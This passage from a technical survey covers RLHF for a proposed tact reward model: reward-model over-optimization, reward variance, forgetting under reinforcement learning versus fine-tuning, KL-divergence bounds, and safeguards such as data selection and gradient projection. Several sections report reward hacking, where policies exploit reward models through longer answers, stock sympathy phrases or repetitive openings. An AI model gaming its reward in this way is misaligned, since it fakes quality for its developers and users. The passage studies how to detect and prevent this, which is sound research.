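Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of quality among responses, and $p$ the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Increasing $K$ beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ nats brings no more real gain and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only 2.3 nats.

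The limit applies to a reward model of any size, so a company with very few tact comparisons could not avoid it just by using a larger model. But the proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so it doesn't account for what a large model has already learned about tact from pretraining. The experiments also used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so a company can't apply the budget in nats directly to a training run.

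In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model of the same size. During training, they regularly checked how often the reward model agreed with a stronger one about the policy's summaries. Agreement fell towards 50%, the level expected by chance, as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policy's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 16% to a peak of 56%, then fell to 21% by the end of training.

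A 2.8-billion-parameter reward model began with similar accuracy, but its accuracy fell much more slowly. Size may not be the only reason, because that experiment also used a larger policy and a different gold model as the judge. In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter reward model raised the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy from 46% to 87%. This was a single run on very short summaries, but it shows that a reward model can improve a policy almost seven times its size.

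Some of the weakness also comes from how training uses the scores. Ono and colleagues estimated how much the reward model would have to change for a response's score to cross its group's average. When they gave less weight to responses whose scores would cross after a small change, the 1-billion-parameter policy finished at 60% instead of 21%.

### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

*Nemotron-Cascade* provides the most direct evidence about capability. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained reward models from the 7-, 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the models scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2, respectively. The researchers then used reward models across this range to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

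With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy earned higher scores largely by writing longer responses, while response length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. After the researchers corrected for style, the policy trained against the smallest reward model also scored substantially lower on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult user requests.

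The policy trained with the larger reward model also scored about 3 percentage points higher on AIME25, though that is only about one of the test's 30 competition mathematics problems. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than a point. These comparisons are between trained policies, so they don't show whether or how far either one fell below the starting model. Still, they suggest that a reward model that rates general quality poorly can leave the policy somewhat weaker at mathematics.

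Training against the small reward model also required more care. Wang, Lee and colleagues added a KL penalty, changed how they averaged the loss over long responses, and compressed the scores into the range from −1 to 1. The best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350 with the penalty alone and at step 950 with all three measures. The extra training raised the ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8, but the AIME25 score fell from 52.6 to 51.2. Training against the 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without any of these measures.

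The 7-billion-parameter model was large by the standards of the tact proposal, but it had to score helpfulness, correctness and everything else people care about. A tact model scores only tact, which is largely a matter of style, so sensitivity to style is less of a fault. The risk is that a small model learns to reward surface marks of tact, such as apologies and stock phrases of sympathy.

Older studies found less benefit from size. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that going from a 13- to a 70-billion-parameter reward model improved best-of-N sampling but brought surprisingly small overall gains in the trained policy, possibly because the policies had not moved far enough for the smaller model's errors to matter. Benchmark scores are also not much help in choosing a reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench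 scores tended to produce worse policies.

### Reward models that write a verdict

Some newer reward models are generative, meaning that they compare two responses and generate a written verdict on which is better, sometimes after reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied them on creative writing, which is closer to tact than to mathematics because no program can check the answer. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it, and used those judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first.

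Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy with verdict-only judges, peak quality rose from 1488 to 1719 Elo points as the judge grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means the higher-rated policy wins about 79% of comparisons. But the best policy overall had 8 billion parameters and a verdict-only judge half its size.

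Policy size mattered more than Gao and colleagues had found, but only with reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their peak when the runs ended, at about step 460. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130, and both then declined. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment doesn't establish that as the cause. With verdict-only judges, larger policies did better. A company that tests its reward model on a small policy and then trains a large one for the same number of steps could therefore train the large one past its peak.

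The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. A reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%. Scott and Roberts similarly got worse results from a more accurate version of their Reddit reward model.

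All these ratings come from the gold judge, which is a verdict-only model. When Raychev and colleagues compared outputs from the two kinds of training using another, much larger judge, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to show which training is better. Outputs can also get high ratings despite a serious fault. In one verdict-only run, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. Training with a tact model could make condolences repetitive in the same way.

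### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a language model poorly. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, raise or lower the probability of a response according to how far its score is from the average for that prompt. Suppose the reward model correctly ranks three responses to a prompt but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. No score is more than 0.01 from the average, so the language model hardly changes. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would give the same ranking and, before any rescaling, an update fifty times as large.

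Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Reward variance measures how widely the scores differ across responses that the policy is likely to write. The training time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold cut in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. Accuracy doesn't affect this bound, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Best-of-N sampling also uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method.

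To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models and used another reward model as the true measure of quality. Some of the reward models were trained on the policy's own responses, some on responses from a public dataset, and some on a mixture. They also built one that ranked responses perfectly but had deliberately compressed scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

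| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked responses perfectly improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

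High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, a 2-billion-parameter model had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in its own score, but real quality did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, which no single leaderboard can reflect.

Slow training is the lesser problem for the company because it mostly wastes computing time. Razin and colleagues also found that models trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given quality with less KL divergence, which a company worried about unwanted changes to its model should value more than speed. With GRPO, low reward variance also matters because normalizing scores within each group amplifies any noise in them.

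### What to check before training

The most useful measure is the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. To estimate it, the company can sample pairs of responses from its chat model, on the prompts it plans to train on, and ask people which is more tactful. With 400 pairs, a measured accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the choice of prompts matters. In their early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the preference training lowered their score on AIME25 by 2 points.

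Best-of-N sampling can preview the effects of stronger optimization without training the policy. Choosing the best of $N$ responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of about $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, which is 2.4 nats for 30 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between reward-model score and real quality for best-of-N and reinforcement learning. If people like the best of 1,000 responses less than the best of 30, heavy training against the same reward model will probably make the policy worse too.

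The company can check variance without human judgments by scoring about eight responses to each training prompt and looking at the spread. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 between two scores means the reward model assigns the higher-scoring response only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. If most gaps are that small, the reward model barely distinguishes between the policy's responses.

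To check for length bias, the company should correlate scores with word counts among responses to the same prompt, then do the same with the human judgments. Tactful replies may well be longer than blunt ones, so some correlation is legitimate, but a much stronger correlation in the scores than in the judgments is a warning sign. Another test is to pad a blunt reply with empty sentences, which should not raise its tact score.

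The company should also check whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes PPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with a range of reward models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different base model, and even top scorers on the benchmark then often failed to help. Wang, Lee and colleagues stably trained policies built on Qwen3 with a reward model from the earlier Qwen2.5, but that reward model had 72 billion parameters, and a mismatch may cause more trouble with a small one. The company should judge the finished policy with a model from a different family, because models with a common origin may share mistaken preferences. Raychev and colleagues could not rule out this possibility in their own results.

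## How reward training changes what a model knows

Even if the reward model passes these checks, the company's chat model may end up answering fewer chemistry questions correctly. A lower score can have several causes inside the chat model, and they need different fixes.

### Three causes of a lower score

Suppose the chat model gave the boiling point of ethanol correctly before the tact training and gets it wrong afterwards. The training may have overwritten the knowledge, so that no prompt produces the right number. It may instead have made the knowledge harder to retrieve, so that the model still gives the right number when the question is phrased differently. Or the right answer may be as easy to retrieve as before, but the reward has made another answer more probable, as in the three-answer example.

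A drop in a benchmark score doesn't show whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on an arithmetic puzzle, using worked solutions from a larger model. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model had probably started to answer every request as if it were a puzzle, since two passes over 10,000 puzzles can hardly have erased its ability to hold a conversation.

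A developer can test whether knowledge is gone or only hidden by trying other prompts, or by briefly retraining the model on some chemistry questions and testing it on others. If the model recovers facts that were not in the retraining, it had never lost them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored abilities that had seemed lost. With the third cause, the correct answer becomes less probable relative to the answers the reward favours but remains more probable than other wrong answers. The extra errors of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models look more like this third cause than like erased knowledge, since most of the models kept their multiple-choice scores.

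There is also some evidence that further training uncovers older behaviour. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models on news-style passages and biomedical documents, without a reward. Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to skills the models had gained after pretraining, namely following instructions, mathematics and programming. Across seven tests, the correlation between what a model gained in post-training and what it then lost was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth, Qwen3-8B.

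The fourth model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, rose from 47.4 to 53.9 after fine-tuning on the news passages. The base model it came from scored 56.5. News passages don't teach reasoning, so the model presumably already had the ability and post-training had suppressed it. If the company's model behaves the same way, the behavior it learned in post-training is at more risk than the chemistry it learned in pretraining. But the fine-tuning sometimes damaged stored knowledge too. Qwen2.5-7B lost 4.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after the same training.

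In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overwriting inside Qwen2.5-3B. They trained the model on science questions and searched for the attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another) on which its chemistry answers depended. The search found 297 heads in the original model, about half of the total. It found 265 after supervised fine-tuning, including 52% of the original 297, and 296 after reinforcement learning, including 68% of the originals.

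With sets this large, chance would give an overlap of about 46% in the first case and 51% in the second. Supervised fine-tuning kept little more of the original set than a random choice would have, while reinforcement learning clearly kept more. According to the paper's method section, reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model. If so, some of the missing heads came back, and fine-tuning can't have permanently destroyed their function. These results come from one small model, however, and only repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much of the difference is noise.

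### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

Tact training contains no chemistry questions, yet it can change the answers to them. Let $g_T$ be the direction in which the weights must move to raise the reward on a tact prompt most quickly, and $g_C$ the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of the correct answer to a chemistry question. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $g_T$ changes that log-probability by about

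$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{correct}) \approx \eta\; g_T \cdot g_C .$$

Tact training improves a chemistry answer if it moves the model's weights partly in the direction that would improve that answer, and makes the answer worse if it moves them partly the opposite way. It has no effect only when the two directions are perpendicular. In a network with billions of weights, two random directions are almost perpendicular, which may be why most unrelated skills survive most training. But directions for related prompts aren't random. A student upset about a failed synthesis writes much like someone upset about something else, so an update that favours reassurance for one will probably favour it for the other.

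In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a toy model, a three-layer network, to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, then continued training it on digits alone. At each step, they compared the update with the direction that would most quickly raise the error on clothes. Updates that changed the digit answers more also tended to point more in that direction.

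In larger models, the damage can appear in unexpected skills. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that read both text and images. In one run, training a 2-billion-parameter model on questions from medical books raised its accuracy on those questions to 99.8% but cut its score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, by 67%. The model still reasoned fluently, but its reasoning no longer matched the picture. Its scores on science and reasoning tests in the same suite rose, so the average hardly changed.

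Few people would have thought to test a model's counting after training it on medical questions. The company has some reason to worry less, because Kumar and colleagues found far less forgetting in four text-only models.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

The main evidence that reward training preserves old skills comes from the language-model experiments in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, and the others with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, the example solutions used in fine-tuning came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

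The researchers measured forgetting with six standard tests, which covered common sense, general knowledge, common falsehoods, following instructions and programming. Cautious training settings cause little forgetting but also little learning, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the six tests stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after mathematics training. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned on the chemistry task.

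Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In the toy model, a curve fitted to predict forgetting from KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

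The toy model also allowed a more direct test. Its new task was to say whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so a 4 labelled "8" counted as correct, and many different sets of answers were perfect. For every image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect set closest in KL divergence to the network's existing output, then used it as the example data for supervised fine-tuning. The network trained this way forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its original answers, and that reinforcement learning does not itself protect knowledge. They could not run this test on the language models, because nobody can calculate the ideal answers for them.

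### Why training on the model's own responses changes it less

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just written. Suppose a chat model solves a problem by method A half of the time and by method B a tenth of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. If it writes 100 responses, about 60 earn a reward, 50 by method A and 10 by method B. Training makes these more probable and the other 40 less, so the model becomes more accurate. But A is still five times as common as B among the rewarded responses, so the model keeps using the two methods in the same ratio and moves towards using A 83% of the time and B 17%.

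This is also the shortest route to a perfect score. Let $S$ be the set of correct responses and $\pi_0$ the starting model. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct responses,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) + \log \frac{1}{\pi_0(S)} .$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The first is zero only when $q$ is the starting model's own distribution over correct responses, which is the distribution that remains after discarding the failures. In the example, the distance is then $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. If the company instead fine-tuned the model on solutions from another model that always used method B, the fine-tuned model would reach the same perfect score at a distance of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

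As training continues, the updated policy writes new responses and the process repeats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealized conditions, this process ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. The proof also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although in the toy model both directions predicted it almost equally well.

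A test of the explanation on the chemistry task compared four training methods. The two that trained the model on its own responses caused little forgetting, even though one of them used only correct responses. The two that used responses from outside caused more forgetting, even though one of them also used examples of mistakes. So the benefit came from training on the model's own responses, whether or not the model also learned from its errors.

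Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting when the model was trained on correct responses it had written before training began. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote fresh responses at the start of each pass through the data.

On-policy training protects less against forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the target moved further away. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network, similar to the toy model in *RL's Razor*, only on clothes before using reinforcement learning to teach it digits. Its accuracy on clothes fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. The tact proposal looks less risky because a preference-tuned model can already write tactful responses and only has to do so more often.

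### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Other groups have found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, but they disagree about the reason and the role of KL divergence. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in a row. With supervised fine-tuning, final accuracy averaged 10.4 points below the best the model had reached on each task, compared with 2.3 points with GRPO. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after supervised fine-tuning but was 48.3% after GRPO.

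ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, had worse results. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 12 points when it was prompted to reason first, but rose by 1 point when it wasn't. The model evidently still had the knowledge, but prompting it to reason first had become a less effective way to elicit it.

Lai and colleagues doubt that the KL penalty explains the result, because removing it made training unstable but left average accuracy on the seven tasks almost unchanged. They suggest the explanation is that GRPO makes no update on a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. The model is therefore not updated on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it towards the example answer every time. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group.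 Models trained this way learned less than those trained with GRPO but in most cases forgot roughly as little, which is evidence against Lai and colleagues' explanation and for the view that on-policy data limits forgetting.

Chen and colleagues, though, found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle moved a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 70.6 on their KL measure without lowering its scores on other tests. Supervised fine-tuning for following instructions moved the same model by 61.1 and lowered those scores by 26 points. Within any one task, reinforcement learning always had the smaller divergence and the smaller drop in scores. KL divergence may therefore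 be useful for comparing two runs on the same prompts but close to useless for comparing runs on different prompts.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found an even less regular pattern in their document training. Their eight correlations between KL divergence and forgetting, one for each combination of two models, two document sets and two tests, ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Three were negative, meaning that runs with greater KL divergence tended to forget less. But each correlation rests on only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. None comes close, so they are weak evidence for or against the rule.

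The finding by Rojas Nunez and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model forgets more the further it moves from its original version. They measured this movement as KL divergence on the prompts from the old tests, where one would expect it to matter most. On those prompts, the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further than the fine-tuned one, yet it kept more of its old skills.

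### From correctness rewards to a learned reward

The evidence for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning is fairly strong. It is weaker for training with a tact model's reward, because these experiments mostly rewarded correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Lai and colleagues added a small reward for correct formatting, and the document training used no reward. Applying these results to a learned reward model is therefore an inference.

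Adding an auxiliary reward model seems partly safe, because on-policy training only reweights responses that the model already writes, wherever the scores come from. If a company wants a more tactful model, rewarding the model's own tactful responses should disturb it less than training it to imitate someone else's.

The rest is more doubtful because a correctness reward produces ties and a learned reward almost never does. Once every response to a prompt is correct, a correctness reward stops pushing the policy to change. In the example above, that could happen after 0.51 nats. A tact model gives every response a slightly different score, so training can keep pushing the policy towards higher-scoring responses. If the starting model wrote the top-scoring response once in a million attempts, training the policy to write it every time would take 13.8 nats. The mechanism that Lai and colleagues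 describe would also stop working, since GRPO amplifies even tiny differences in score.

The company could bring the ties back by giving a reward of 1 to any response above some tact score and 0 to the rest. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the reward depends on how closely a model's prediction matches the actual outcome. A separate embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings, measures the match. The researchers found that a reward of 1 or 0 was harder for the policy to exploit than a graded one.

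But ties don't deal with the third cause of a lower score. A tact reward can favour a wrong answer on the training prompts, which a reliable correctness reward never does. On-policy training doesn't prevent this. In the three-answer example, the model already gives the reassuring wrong answer 30% of the time, so the reward has plenty of those responses to reinforce.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

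There is one guarantee that holds for any reward and any training method. Suppose each response gets a quality score $s(y)$ between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let $A$ be the set of responses that training has made more probable, with total probability $q$ before training and $p$ after. The average score rises most if every response in $A$ scores 1 and every other response scores 0, so

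$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \sum_y s(y)\big(\pi(y) - \pi_0(y)\big) \le p - q .$$

The same argument applied to $1 - s$ shows that the score can't fall by more than $p - q$ either.

The next step is to relate $p - q$ to the KL divergence. Sorting the responses into just two groups, $A$ and the rest, discards information and can't increase the divergence, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \ge p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q} .$$

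As a function of $p$, the right-hand side is zero and flat at $p = q$. Its second derivative is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is never less than 4, so the function is at least $2(p-q)^2$. Putting the two steps together gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]\,\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)} .$$

The second step is Pinsker's inequality. The limit also holds for averages over many prompts, with the average KL divergence on the right.

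In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the policy moved 0.12 nats, so accuracy could have changed by at most about 0.25. Accuracy fell by 0.20, which shows that a badly aimed reward can do nearly as much harm as this limit allows.

The limit that KL divergence places on the loss is usually too loose to help in real training runs. It guarantees a loss of no more than 5 percentage points only if the divergence stays below 0.005 nats for the whole response. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. A policy that moves by 0.01 nats per word reaches 2 nats in 200 words.

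The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which someone measured the divergence. Suppose one adjustable weight affects responses to both grief prompts and chemistry questions. On the grief prompts, training shifts the log-odds of a tactful response from 0 to 0.2. The share of tactful responses rises from 50% to 55%, a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. If the weight has ten times as much influence on a chemistry question, the same change could shift the log-odds of the correct answer from 2 to 0, and accuracy would drop from 88% to 50%. If KL divergence is measured only on the grief prompts, the training log would show values close to zero throughout.

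Kumar and colleagues generalize this with a transfer coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the change on a held-out skill to the change on a set of monitored prompts, over all the directions in which training moves the weights. For small changes, the drift on the skill is at most this coefficient times the drift on the monitored prompts. If training moves the weights in a direction that affects the skill but not the monitored prompts, the coefficient is infinite and gives no limit on the drift. Something close to this happened in their experiments, where the 2-billion-parameter model still lost 36% on one of the other tests despite a KL penalty on the medical questions.

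The company can avoid this gap by measuring the divergence on chemistry prompts. This requires only responses from the new model and the probabilities both models assign to them, not an answer key. A value near zero would mean that the answers to those prompts had hardly changed. A large value would be a reason to test accuracy, but it would not show harm, because rewording the answers also raises the divergence.

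## Safeguards against capability loss during and after training

If the chat model's chemistry scores start to fall, the company can respond at almost every stage, from choosing the training data to averaging the weights after training. Most safeguards also give up some of the model's new tact, so a fair comparison measures how much chemistry ability each one preserves for the same loss of tact.

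### Choosing the training data

Some training examples harm a model's capabilities far more than others. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Bai and colleagues' human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), so there was no separate reward model.

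They scored each pair of responses on three features. One is the reference margin,

$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A large positive margin means that the starting model already favours the better response, so the pair has little to teach it. A large negative margin means that training has to overturn a strong habit. The other two features are the difference in length between the responses and the vocabulary that the pair shares with general capability tests.

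To see which features mattered, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into five equal groups by each feature and trained a separate copy of Llama on every group. Training on the pairs with the safest margins lowered the average score on five general tests by 0.08 points, and training on those with the riskiest margins lowered it by 3.48. For differences in length, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19 points. Shared vocabulary made no clear difference to forgetting, although their theory predicts one. It mainly reduced how much the model learned from the pairs.

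On this evidence, keeping chemistry-like text out of the tact data may do little to protect the language model's chemistry ability. The company still has a reason to leave out actual chemistry questions when it trains the language model against a tact model, because the tact model may score wrong answers above correct ones.

Kim and colleagues then combined the three scores and kept the safest 5% of pairs. The table gives their results for Llama in percentage points. "Loss" is the fall in the average score on the general tests. "Gain" is the rise in the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other response.

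| Training data | Helpfulness: loss | Helpfulness: gain | Harmlessness: loss | Harmlessness: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 | 3.76 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Safest 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Training on a random 5% of the data avoids most of the loss, probably because it takes about 50 steps instead of about 1,000. In the harmlessness runs, careful selection beat random choice by only 0.15 points on average across the general tests. One more correct answer on the 164-problem programming test would raise that average by almost as much. Selection made more difference to the gain from training, but that gain is measured in probabilities, and better probabilities don't guarantee better responses.

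A company that trains against a reward model has no fixed preference pairs to filter, but it can still apply the simplest part of the result by training briefly on a small set of prompts.

### KL penalties and old data

The usual safeguard during training is a stronger KL penalty, because among runs on the same prompts, those that stay closer to the starting model tend to forget less. A stronger penalty also limits how much the model improves on the new reward.

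Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, using PPO with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients reduced the reward and only partly prevented losses on older skills. Coefficients below 0.05 didn't raise the reward either, because the model collapsed before it reached its best score, suddenly refusing questions or breaking off mid-sentence. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, found a similar trade-off with DPO. A stronger penalty raised average benchmark scores but lowered GPT-4's ratings of the model's chat responses.

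The penalty also covers only the training prompts. OpenAI addressed this gap when it trained InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it reported that preference tuning had made the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the policy maximizes

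$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big].$$

The last term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to about 28. Adding this term greatly reduced the capability losses and worked better than raising the KL coefficient. In several cases the new model beat GPT-3, and people liked its responses about as much as before.

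PPO-ptx needs extra computing and access to the pretraining data, which developers of open models often keep private. A sample of the data may also be too small to cover everything worth keeping. Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data are public. They mixed in up to 1.6 billion tokens of that data, four times the 400 million tokens used for preference training but only about 0.1% of the original 1.2 trillion. This preserved reading comprehension better than averaging the weights did, but preserved common sense and translation less well.

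The company knows which skill it most wants to keep, so it could mix in chemistry questions instead, with a reward for correct answers.

### Restricting the update

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the ways in which the weights can change. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, training adjusts only 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. This saves memory, and the company can get its original model back by removing the adapter.

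LoRA is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because its low rank limits how many directions the weight change can take but not how large the change is. Lin and colleagues found that LoRA reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward somewhat. In experiments by Lu and colleagues on three models, LoRA changed the average benchmark score by −0.1, +0.2 and +0.6 points compared with ordinary training, and usually lowered the chat ratings.

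Gradient projection chooses the forbidden directions deliberately. A small step along the tact gradient $g_T$ changes a chemistry answer in proportion to $g_T \cdot g_C$, so the method subtracts the part of $g_T$ that lies along the chemistry gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_T = g_T - (g_T \cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{g_C}{\|g_C\|}.$$

Suppose $g_T = (-3, 4)$ and $g_C$ points along the first axis. The ordinary step makes the correct chemistry answer less probable. The projected step, $(0, 4)$, leaves its probability almost unchanged and keeps 64% of the ordinary step's improvement in tact. But if $g_T$ had been $(3, 4)$, the ordinary step would have improved the chemistry answer, and projection would have removed that improvement.

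In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. They protected two directions, one for general helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and estimated each from at most 200 examples. They had to recalculate the directions every few steps, because otherwise the method stopped protecting the model's recall of facts.

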